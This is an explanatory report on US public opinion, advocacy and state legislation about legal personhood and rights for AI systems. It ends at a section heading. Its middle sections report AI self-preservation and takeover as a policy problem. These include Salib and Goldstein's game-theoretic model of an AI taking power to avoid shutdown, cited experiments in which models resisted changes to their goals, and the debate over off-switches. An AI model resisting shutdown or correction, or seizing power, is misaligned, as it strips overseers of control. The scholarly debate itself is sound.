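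The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of that effect. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. 22% agreed for AI without subjective experience and 43% for AI with it, a difference of 21 points. If the share of Americans who believe that existing systems are sentient rose from 17% to 37%, and each new believer became 21 points more likely to support welfare protection, total support would rise by about four points (21% of 20). That is half of the fall in support for welfare standards since 2021. The true effect might be smaller, because asking about both kinds of system together invites people to contrast them. It might be larger if people who come to believe in a particular companion's mind feel more strongly than people who imagine one for a survey.

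People would also have to become fairly confident that AI systems have minds. The median member of the public wanted to be 67% sure that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, but put the chance that one already did at 5%. Even the users who protested over GPT-4o, who were far more attached than most people, demanded access and accountability much more often than rights.

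### Would the public split into two camps?

Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to support legal protection and personhood for sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues' estimates also suggest that liberal and younger respondents were somewhat more favourable to treating sentient AIs well. But these traits are poor predictors by themselves, because the Prolific sample was less concerned about AI than the national one despite being more liberal, slightly younger and less religious.

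The issue has not become partisan either. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its exclusion bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review.

Religion could sharpen the division, although the evidence so far comes more from politicians than from polls. The Regulatory Review reports that the sponsor of Ohio's exclusion bill, when asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image and that moral agency comes from this. More convincing chatbots might change the mind of a secular sceptic who is waiting for scientific evidence, but they give someone who holds this religious view little reason to reconsider.

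Use of AI companions may eventually matter more than political party. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care about AI systems and people who flatly oppose them. The psychologist Lucius Caviola made a similar forecast in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), arguing that relationships with AI could strengthen convictions about its sentience and rights, and that these convictions might spread through much of society. If experts also disagreed, people could follow whichever authorities suited their intuitions. In his more pessimistic scenario, opposing groups take rigid positions, and the dispute leads to social conflict or tension between countries.

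*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed experts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts expected substantial disagreement about whether such minds exist and what people owe them. People who study digital minds professionally may overestimate how much the public will care about them.

Public opinion is currently too one-sided to produce much conflict over levels 3 and 4. A legislature can rule out votes for AI systems without upsetting many people. Protection from mistreatment is more likely to divide the public, because 48% supported it in 2024 and 28% opposed it.

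### What happened to pets, elephants and pigs

Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) argued in *What will society think about AI consciousness?* that the psychological, social and economic factors that shape how people see animal minds will also shape how they see AI minds. American animal law offers a test of whether belief in a mind is enough to produce rights. If it is, animals should have rights, because most people already accept that animals can feel. In the 2024 survey, 91% of the public wanted society to protect animals' welfare for the animals' own sake, more than twice the share who said the same of AI with subjective experience.

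Pets have done fairly well legally. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, some people refused to evacuate because rescuers would not take their animals. Congress responded with the Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006, which required states and cities seeking certain federal funds to plan for pets in emergencies. Every state now lets owners set up a trust to pay for an animal's care after the owner dies. Since 2017, Alaska has required divorce courts to consider an animal's well-being when deciding who keeps it, and several other states have passed pet-custody laws.

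None of these laws made a pet a legal person. An evacuated dog is still its owner's property, and a human trustee controls the money in a pet trust. A court can also cut the amount. A New York judge reduced the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's $12 million trust for her dog to $2 million.

Lawsuits seeking legal personhood for animals have failed in the higher US courts. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked New York's courts to free a chimpanzee named Tommy and later an elephant named Happy. An appeals court ruled against Tommy in 2014, reasoning that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. New York's highest court rejected Happy's case by five votes to two in 2022, and Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a similar case for five elephants in 2025. The group is now challenging a Utah law that denies personhood to both animals and AI, so advocates for animals and for AI systems already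 have a shared reason to oppose it.

Farm animals show what happens when protection costs an industry money. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food, and the government does not apply the humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up most of the land animals killed for food in the United States. Farmers have a concentrated interest in keeping these exemptions, while opposition to factory farming is diffuse. Voters have sometimes gone around the legislature, as in 2018, when about 63% of California voters approved a ballot measure that banned the sale of pork, eggs and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. The pork industry challenged the measure in court and lost at the US Supreme Court in 2023.

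If AI systems followed the same pattern, the first successful laws would help owners keep their companions. A state might require companies to give notice before retiring a model, or let someone leave money in trust to keep a companion running. Lawsuits to have a chatbot recognised as a person would probably fail. Developers would fight a general ban on deletion or retraining, as the pork industry fought California's measure, and supporters of a ban would struggle to match the 63% of the vote that measure won. Even the laws that help owners might take longer to pass than similar laws for pets did, because about two-thirds of US households have a pet, while few adults use chatbots for companionship.

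The comparison with animals has limits, and some of them favour AI systems. The court objected that Tommy, a chimpanzee, cannot have duties, but an AI system can follow instructions, keep records and carry out a contract. Most of the public thinks that a system with subjective experience should be accountable. The law protected animals without holding them responsible, but it could hold AI systems responsible before it protects them, if it ever does.

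Unlike an elephant, a chatbot can also plead not to be switched off, and a user may find that more persuasive than any philosophical argument. The plea would be weak evidence of feeling, since developers train chatbots on human writing and can change what they write about themselves. Breeders took many generations to make dogs affectionate, but a developer can change how a chatbot treats all its users almost overnight. The developer can make a companion warm enough to keep subscribers and also train it to deny that it has feelings, which may limit any demand for rights.

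Most Americans also think that sentient AI would be harmful, whereas few people expect elephants to endanger humanity. A law against switching off an AI system could therefore alarm people who would gladly protect a harmless animal.

Finally, people can treat dogs and pigs differently because they are different animals, but the same AI model can be one person's companion and do unpaid programming for another. A law that protected the model itself would affect every business that used the model, so developers and their customers would have reason to oppose the law. A law that protected only the user's relationship with a companion, such as a right to keep its memory and conversation history, would not affect other uses and would face less resistance.

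## What do AI-rights advocates want, and how strong are they?

Advocates of AI rights disagree about what they want, and few of them ask for rights for the systems people use today. Some want protection for any system that might be able to suffer. Others want AI systems to own property because they believe it would make humans safer. Still others only want legislatures to leave the question open. They are weak as an organised interest, and most of their influence comes from their arguments.

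### Four aims under one name

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) comes closest to a campaign for present-day systems. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in December 2024 after conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Maya (Crouse 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). He treats Maya as a co-founder. In Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*, Maya lists among the group's aims protecting "beings like me from deletion, denial and forced obedience". Protection from deletion belongs at level 2. An end to forced obedience would go further, because a developer could not sell the work of a system that was free to refuse it. UFAIR claims only that an AI system might be conscious, not that every one is.

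The philosophers Jeff Sebo, Robert Long and Jonathan Birch also start from uncertainty but reach more modest conclusions. Sebo and Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, such as one in a thousand, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. Most Americans would require a far higher standard of proof. Birch calls for proportionate precautions wherever sentience is a realistic possibility. Neither position requires legal personhood. A company could respond by testing its models for signs of distress, and a government by funding research.

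Tony Rost, a former technology executive, applies the same reasoning to governments. Around the start of 2024 he founded the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN), which drafted model legislation and graded 30 governments on their readiness for sentient AI. Rost told an online forum, "We don't claim current systems are sentient." *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) cites an assessment of AI architectures against six theories of consciousness. The assessment found that none of the architectures was a strong candidate for consciousness, but it did not rule out future ones.

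Some legal scholars want AI systems to have rights for reasons unrelated to feelings. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want capable AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them (level 3). A forum essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, discusses a broader version in which AI agents would own themselves and have many of the rights of human adults.

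*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes something closer to level 1. AI systems would run companies with narrow purposes, inside a holding company that humans control and that carries the final liability. Brensing writes for the AGI Rights Project but does not claim that AI systems are conscious. He is preparing a trial with limited companies in the European Union.

Finally, some advocates mainly object to deciding now. Alexander and Caviola think today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and they suggest that narrow bans, such as bans on AI systems marrying or voting, would address the public's fears better than a ban on all legal status. They also want small trials and a government committee to study the question. In The Regulatory Review, Rost calls the exclusion laws "premature and too categorical". People who hold this view could support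 a trial such as Delaware's without wanting any AI system to have rights.

### Why property might make an AI system safer

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most developed argument for level 3. It concerns future systems that can carry out long plans, have goals their makers did not intend, and are strong enough to resist control but not to be sure of winning a fight with humanity. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it once the mismatch in goals becomes clear, and the system, expecting this, has a strong incentive to strike first.

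Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between one AI system and humanity. Humans "attack" by permanently shutting down or retraining the system, and the system attacks by permanently taking power from humans. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order and relative size matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
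| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

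Threatening to punish the system would not help, because it already expects to be shut down and has nothing more to lose. A level 2 law against deletion might help a little. Suppose the law made humans treat an obedient system better, so that exploitation gave the system 1,500 and humans 3,500. The system would then rather obey than fight (1,500 against 1,000), and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone (3,500 against 3,000).

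But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the system more than 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so no level of protection would satisfy both sides. Humans also give something up by protecting the system, so it would have reason to doubt that they would keep their promise.

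Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own ends. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would be worth, and an attack would end the trading. A court could enforce each small contract, but not a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. The system would also need property rights, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue over deliberate harm, so that nobody could force a bad bargain on it by threatening to destroy it.

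If an AI system could own property, courts could punish it with fines, or bar it from a market as they would strike off a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein suggest using such penalties to stop AI systems from buying weapons or improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the fines on how much a violation helped a system gain power, because an early step towards taking control may do no immediate damage.

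This reasoning gives little support to Delaware's AIC. The agent that runs an AIC owns nothing, so a fine would hurt the company's owner but not the agent, unless the developer had trained the agent to care about the company's money. Level 1 may help victims, but it would not give an AI system the incentive that Salib and Goldstein describe.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, even with contract rights, attacking first is still the best choice for both sides if each expects the other to attack. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest granting rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems, because the sacrifice would make it a believable sign of good faith.

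They also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. With their numbers, that is true only if discounting stays below 0.06% per trade. If each side valued every trade 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, and a successful surprise attack would still be worth more. Trades that grew more valuable over time would raise this limit, but an impatient system, or one that expected to be replaced soon, might still prefer to attack.

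Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system might pay people to maintain its data centres even if it could do the work better itself, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They concede that this trade could fail if the system needed the same scarce energy people need to survive, and that rights could increase the danger if a system used its earnings to become strong enough to win a war with almost no losses.

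As evidence that trade discourages violence, they cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. But peace may lead countries to trade more, so an experiment they cite is more convincing. Researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. This result may not apply to trade between humans and AIs, because the Israelis and Palestinians were all human, and neither group could copy themselves or expect to become far stronger than the other within a few years.

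Salib and Goldstein expect their proposal to win support more easily than rights based on welfare, because humans would benefit from it too. They add in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024) that political rights are probably unnecessary for safety, so supporters need not defend voting rights for AI systems. In polls so far, however, more Americans would protect a sentient AI system from mistreatment than would give it legal rights. The pollsters did not explain the safety argument, which might change some minds.

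### Could people still switch the system off?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks giving AI systems rights would make them more dangerous. He told the Guardian that rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", according to *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* (2026). He also said that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments.

Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon replied in October 2026 with *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a future system is a natural person with a very strong right to go on existing. That right conflicts with humans' right to protection from catastrophe. When people's rights conflict, courts weigh one against the other and require a fair process, which is how the law can imprison a dangerous person without abolishing the right to liberty.

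Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill switch, which deletes a system permanently, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state. Deletion would be hard to reconcile with a right to exist. Suspension is reversible, and they conclude that US law would permit it in almost every situation that matters for safety, as long as someone regularly reviewed whether the system was still dangerous. They oppose building such systems and treat their proposal as a backup in case a ban fails.

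They also argue that a system with rights might be easier to switch off, because a system that expected to be stored and fairly reviewed would have less reason to resist than one that expected deletion. This is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and it depends on the system believing the promise of storage and fair review.

The legal argument overcomes Bengio's objection as he stated it, because people could still shut the system down. A review need not delay an urgent shutdown either. In some emergencies, US law already lets officials act first, for example by destroying spoiled food, and lets the owner challenge them afterwards. But a review could become dangerous if the system argued its case better than the humans opposing it. Someone would also have to decide whether a model running as a million copies was entitled to a single hearing or one for each copy.

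Safety work also requires more than switching systems off. *Debatable AI Persons*, an essay on how to treat systems whose moral status is in doubt, warns that even partial protections would "hobble" testing, confinement and changes made without the system's consent. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* replies that developers could take a system offline to correct its goals if they followed due process. A developer could also store the original and retrain a copy. But if nobody ever judged the original safe to restart, it would stay in storage indefinitely, and a court might come to see that as equivalent to deletion.

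Alexander and Simon also disagree with Salib and Goldstein about which rights would prevent conflict between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would achieve little without trade. In a companion paper, Alexander and Simon argue that trade may be enough for ordinary bargains, but that a conflict over survival may require the stronger rights of a natural person. So even the advocates who put human safety first have no single bill to support.

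### How much political weight do they have?

The groups whose names mention AI rights or protection are tiny. In August 2025 UFAIR claimed three human members and seven AI systems, according to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*. SAPAN has since split into The Harder Problem, which does educational work, and a fund for advocacy. Rost's grant application on Manifund, *Prebunking AI consciousness before the frames harden*, describes the educational work as a part-time commitment alongside his main career. The Harder Problem has 12 scientific advisers, who lend it credibility but are not a lobbying staff.

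The researchers write more than they lobby. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field's year, lists drafts of two books on AI consciousness and welfare, an announcement of a third, and a new podcast about whether AI is conscious. The same few people also appear in several roles. Goldstein co-wrote one of the draft books on AI welfare as well as the safety argument for property rights. Alexander wrote with Caviola about keeping the law open and with Simon about the off-switch, and Sebo has advised Rost's organisation. This overlap makes it easy for them to exchange ideas, but it also means a long list of publications can make the movement look larger than it is.

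AI-rights advocates have had little success in legislatures. No legislator is known to have introduced SAPAN's model legislation. Researchers who investigated the exclusion bills introduced in twelve states since 2022 found virtually no organised opposition to them. In Utah, a national environmental group asked the governor to veto one, but that bill also denied personhood to land and water. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the bill passed the House by 58 votes to 11 and the Senate by 19 to 6.

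In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the law professor Matthew Liebman describes such laws as a response to campaigns for animals, nature and AI, and calls this kind of backlash "virtually inevitable" as those campaigns continue. But Idaho passed its law excluding AI in 2022, before either SAPAN or UFAIR existed. Campaigns for rivers and animals provoked the early laws, and legislators added AI almost as an afterthought.

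Advocates may have stayed away partly because they had little to lose at the time. Alexander and Caviola point out that the exclusion laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no rights. The laws matter mainly for future systems, which cannot lobby today. Olson's exception for causes with enormous stakes could cover some of the researchers, but they have put more effort into persuading academics and AI companies than into persuading legislators.

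Companies may be easier for advocates to influence than legislatures. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to study the welfare of its models, and a sympathetic company can adopt a researcher's suggestion without a vote. This gives a small group of experts disproportionate influence over how developers treat AI systems, but no power to stop a developer that changes its mind.

### The lawsuit in Utah

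The most direct legal challenge to an exclusion law comes from an animal-rights group. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water or weather. On 29 January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn the law. The group calls itself the only US civil rights organisation working solely for the rights of nonhuman animals, so AI systems would benefit from a victory only because the same law covers them.

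The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued in its complaint that Utah's legislature had taken over the courts' job of developing the common law case by case. In the group's view, the state constitution does not let legislators dictate the result of cases that nobody has yet brought. It asked the court to declare the whole law unconstitutional.

The state responded on 21 March 2025 by asking the court to dismiss the case, according to Davis, who writes for the Nonhuman Rights Project. The two sides then argued over whether the group could sue. Utah had allowed people with no direct injury to bring some cases of public importance, but a new law, S.B. 203, set stricter conditions. The group replied that those conditions could not apply because it had sued under the old rules and the new law covered a different type of claim.

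An AI system would find it even harder to bring such a case. *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences*, a forum post, notes that the law might prevent an AI system from filing a lawsuit. If the Nonhuman Rights Project won, Utah's judges would only regain the power to consider personhood for AI. They could still refuse it, as higher courts in other states have done for animals.

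### What chatbots say about themselves

AI systems already speak in favour of their own rights, at least with some users. One system, Maya, said that being told it was "just code" made it feel unseen (The Guardian, *Maya's reply... 'When I'm told I'm just code, I feel unseen'*, 2025). Researchers say that AI models "seem to increasingly behave" as though they were sentient (Gioino, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, 2026).

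Humanlike conversation can persuade prominent people to take AI consciousness seriously. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026), a newsletter on digital minds, reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins thinks the burden of proof has shifted to those who deny that AI is conscious, because models such as Claude can easily pass for human in conversation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Dawkins had mistaken what a system writes for what happens inside it.

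Maya's statements are especially weak evidence, because a chatbot adapts to its user. Samadi called Maya "darling" and discussed AI welfare with it at length. The same model might have politely agreed with a user who insisted that chatbots were mere tools.

Developers also decide what their systems should say about themselves. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that treats Claude's moral status as an open question. In 2025 Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that under the company's published rules its models should acknowledge that the question of consciousness is complex, but that they often just answered "no". Suleyman, at Microsoft, wants AI that does not present itself as a person. If a legislature questioned the three companies' systems, it could therefore get three different answers, which would be better evidence of how the systems were trained than of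 whether they have feelings.

A system's actions against its developer's wishes may be more informative. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, though their developers had not asked them to resist. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid losing it, whether or not it feels anything, so resistance is better evidence for the safety argument than for the welfare one.

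An AI advocate also depends on its developer to keep existing. UFAIR's seven AI members ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

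## Who opposes legal status for AI, and how far have they got?

Opponents of legal status for AI have had much more success in legislatures than its advocates. State lawmakers have introduced 23 bills since 2022 to limit the rights AI systems could hold, according to WIRED (2026), and four states have enacted laws that deny AI legal status. All four have Republican governors and Republican-controlled legislatures. But most of the bills have not become law, and the sponsors of the first ones were more concerned with the legal status of rivers and animals than with that of AI.

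### From Idaho to Tennessee

In 2020 Florida barred its local governments from giving legal rights to plants, animals or bodies of water, after residents of one county tried to secure rights for two rivers. Idaho passed a broader law in 2022 and was the first state to include AI. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Tammy Nichols, warned that groups were using personhood to keep people away from natural resources, according to Liebman. She told a committee about an orangutan that had arrived in Florida with personhood from another country, and about a planned Texas brothel that would give its robots workers' rights. Liebman argues that the sponsors of these laws relied on apocryphal examples. When a colleague asked whether nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols conceded that nobody there was seeking it and called her bill "proactive".

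Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that could have covered human beings and companies. Within a week she replaced it with a version that specified nonhuman animals and preserved the status of existing companies. The Senate passed it 30 to 5.

North Dakota followed in 2023 with *House Bill No. 1361*. The enacted text only changes the state's general definition of "person" to exclude "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". An earlier version would have declared an individual's rights superior to those of AI systems, animals and corporations. Liebman considers the final law weaker than Idaho's, because it guides how other statutes are read but doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

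Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, got the idea from a constituent in time for the 2024 session and at first laughed at it. He changed his mind after searching online and concluding that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. His law excludes eleven categories, including AI, from legal personhood. It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as those of human beings, so it denies AI systems both. In May 2025 a trial judge dismissed the Nonhuman Rights Project's challenge to the law, ruling that the dispute was not one for a court to decide.

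Tennessee's law is the first to concern only machines. Its sponsors filed the bill in February 2025, but it made little progress until the following year. The Senate passed it by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have defined "life", "human being" and "person", but the summary of the enacted law in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* mentions only "person".

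| State and year | How the law excludes AI | What else it excludes | Final House vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Bans granting it personhood | Nature, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | 50–17 |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Leaves it out of the definition of "person" | Nature, animals, inanimate objects | 85–5 |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise its personhood | Ten other categories, including land, plants and weather | 58–11 |
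| Tennessee, 2026 | Leaves it out of the definition of "person" | Algorithms, software, hardware and machines | 93–2 |

These laws clearly obstruct levels 3 and 4, at which the system itself would hold rights, but they do much less to block level 1. Alexander and Caviola point out in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the laws do not address whether a non-person can run a company. An arrangement like Delaware's AIC could therefore be lawful in those states. Idaho may be an exception, because its law protects only the kinds of company the state recognised before July 2022. Level 2 also remains possible, since cruelty laws already protect animals without making them legal persons.

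By September 2026, bills had appeared in twelve states and passed in four. Of the rest, Oklahoma's came closest to passing. Its House approved the ban by 94 votes to 2 on 23 March, and a Senate committee backed it on 16 April, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). The full Senate never voted on it, and BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May. Sessions also ended without a law in Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin, so sponsors in all five states will have to file new bills in 2027 if they want to try again. Ohio's bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

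### How the wording spread

Most of the bills are based on a few earlier ones. Oklahoma's resembles Idaho's, including the clause that preserves existing companies. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its eleven categories, according to The Regulatory Review. As a result, a Washington bill that began with a dispute over a river also excludes AI and "atmospheric gases".

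A third group goes further and declares that AI systems have no minds. Missouri's *HB 1462*, from 2025, would have made AI systems "non-sentient entities" under state law and barred them from marriage. Ohio's House Bill 469 used nearly the same words a few months later. Two Missouri representatives then filed the text separately for 2026, as *HB 1769* and *HB 1746*, and Wisconsin considered a similar bill.

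*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a longer study of all these bills, reports "ample evidence of coordination across state lines". The matching lists leave little doubt that legislators copied one another, but they could have done this without a central organiser, because bills are public and a sponsor can take one from another state's website. Researchers at Brown University and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions and found that the bills often contained language borrowed from one another (ACLU, 2026).

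There is some evidence of a network behind the first law. Nichols belonged to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, but her membership does not establish that the council wrote or distributed her bill. In Utah, Brooks says a constituent suggested the idea, which suggests a less organised beginning there.

### What Ohio's bill would do

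The most ambitious bill is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. Its definition of AI includes "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence", so it would cover future systems however capable they became. Under the bill, no AI system could "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

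The bill would also void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as an officer, director or manager of a company. An AI system could not own property, and whatever it produced would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Unlike the four enacted laws, the bill would therefore also block level 1. For example, an Ohio business could not put an AI agent in charge of its delivery company, even if the company held enough money to pay every victim.

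The bill would generally expose businesses that use AI to more liability than those that develop it. It makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, even when somebody misused the system. A developer would be liable if a defect caused the harm, but not merely because a customer misused the product. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system could therefore face a claim that the system's developer would not. However, the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates an AI system, which makes the distinction between owners and developers unclear.

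The bill's text gives plaintiffs more grounds for holding a parent company liable than the intentional wrongdoing Ehrett thought they had to show. They could also succeed by showing that someone deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, or used the corporate structure to deflect liability. A developer that put a dangerous chemical plant into an entity with $20 million, specifically to limit its losses, would meet the first test. Another clause forbids companies to use liability exemptions to evade responsibility for direct harm, particularly where they were reckless, negligent or deceptive. A court might read that clause as removing much of the protection for the owner of a careless subsidiary.

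### Why opponents want exclusion

Farming, property and natural resource interests came first, and none of them needed the bills to cover AI. Nichols told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. In North Dakota, the Pet Advocacy Network's *North Dakota Legislative Overview* (2023) listed the exclusion bill as the pet lobby's only priority in the state that year. According to NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*, supporters there also argued that campaigners wanted personhood for bodies of water in order to limit access to resources. Hunter Abell introduced Washington's bill three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

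Religious belief in human uniqueness gives a reason to exclude AI permanently, however capable or convincing chatbots become. Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor in Tennessee, wanted to separate AI from "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, based his bill on the principle that rights come from a Creator, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). Claggett told reporters that even if a donkey could speak, it would not be human, possibly alluding to the talking donkey in the Bible.

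Some states deny personhood to AI but grant it to embryos. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the California Law Review, draws on legislative records and conversations with representatives to conclude that these states use human genetics as the test for personhood, regardless of what an embryo or an AI system can do.

Accountability is the motive most likely to appeal to people who don't share those beliefs. Claggett said he wanted to stop people from claiming "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*. Maynard also wanted to prevent companies from blaming their software for accidents. But denying AI personhood does not make a company pay. If an AI delivery agent injures someone, its owner can still argue that nobody was careless, even if the agent is legally a thing. A separate rule has to define when the owner is liable, and none of the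 four enacted laws contains one.

The connection with child safety is even weaker. Michele Reneau, the House sponsor in Tennessee, cited teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. But a child can become just as attached to a chatbot in a state that has declared it a non-person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls this argument for exclusion "particularly tenuous". Maynard seems to have recognised that child safety and legal status are different issues, because he filed a separate bill to stop companies from offering humanlike companions to minors.

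Concern for family life explains the clauses on marriage. When Maynard presented his bill, he mentioned "stories of people trying to marry AI companions", according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. No jurisdiction allows such a marriage, and the users who protested over GPT-4o did not demand it. Writing for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett raises a broader worry, arguing that law develops by analogy and that the rights courts have given to companies could lead judges to recognise some form of personhood for AI.

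Other opponents fear that people will lose control. At the Future of Life Institute, Brakel worries that copied AI systems could outvote humans, while Hoel and Aguirre expect small grants of status to lead to larger ones. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, feared losing control to groups such as the World Economic Forum, which he said wanted to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. He and the institute both want AI excluded, but they would hardly agree on the reasons or on what else the law should do.

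These differences matter most for level 1. Someone who only wants victims to receive compensation could accept an AI-run company with enough capital and insurance. Those conditions would not satisfy someone who thinks an AI system should never run a company. A farmer who worries about legal rights for cows may have no opinion on AI-run companies.

### How a scattered public won

The exclusion laws seem hard to explain with Olson's theory. Most Americans oppose legal rights even for a sentient AI system, but few would gain noticeably from a ban, so the theory predicts that they will not organise to get one. Four states passed bans even though, as predicted, these opponents did not organise.

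The main reason is that the laws took no existing rights from AI systems, cost the state nothing and disappointed almost nobody. Most of the sponsors were Republicans, but Democrats also had little reason to object. Tennessee's House has 75 Republicans, so at least 18 of the 93 members who voted for its bill must have been Democrats. One of Oklahoma's co-sponsors was a Democrat. In Idaho, the Democratic senator Grant Burgoyne said personhood for AI and animals struck him as "a little too 'woke'".

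No industry is known to have fought the bills. Developers already own their systems, so a law that keeps those systems at level 0 takes nothing from them. Wisconsin's lobbying register, the State of Wisconsin's *Legislative Efforts* (2026), shows that a video game association and a bankers' association registered an interest in that state's bill, but the game makers listed their position only as "other". Other laws would have cost AI companies more. Clark (2025), in a newsletter on state legislation that also covered Ohio's bill, noted that the industry regarded state regulation like Colorado's broad AI law as its biggest threat. When states proposed rules for chatbots, which would have cost companies money, Google took part openly.

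Concentrated interests helped start the process, but they were concerned with animals and land. In Yandle's terms, farmers were the bootleggers and religious conservatives the Baptists. Both could support the same bill because a single sentence protected the livestock business and affirmed that only humans are persons. That sentence also included AI. After Idaho and Utah enacted their laws, legislators elsewhere could copy the wording without paying anyone to write it.

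The bill's treatment of nature less clearly reflected public opinion. A Utah State University survey found that 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. Their legislature ruled that out in the same bill that ruled out legal status for AI. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, but a large conservative majority had the votes to pass it.

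A bill can also fail because little is at stake. Time is short at the end of a session, so a sponsor must persuade legislative leaders to choose one bill over another, and a ban on something that does not yet exist can easily wait. Whatever the Senate's reason for not acting, the Oklahoma bill had almost unanimous support in the House and still died without being voted down. The laws would face stronger opposition if Delaware's AIC became profitable, because owners and registration firms would then have money at stake and would lobby states that banned AI managers.

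### Making developers pay instead

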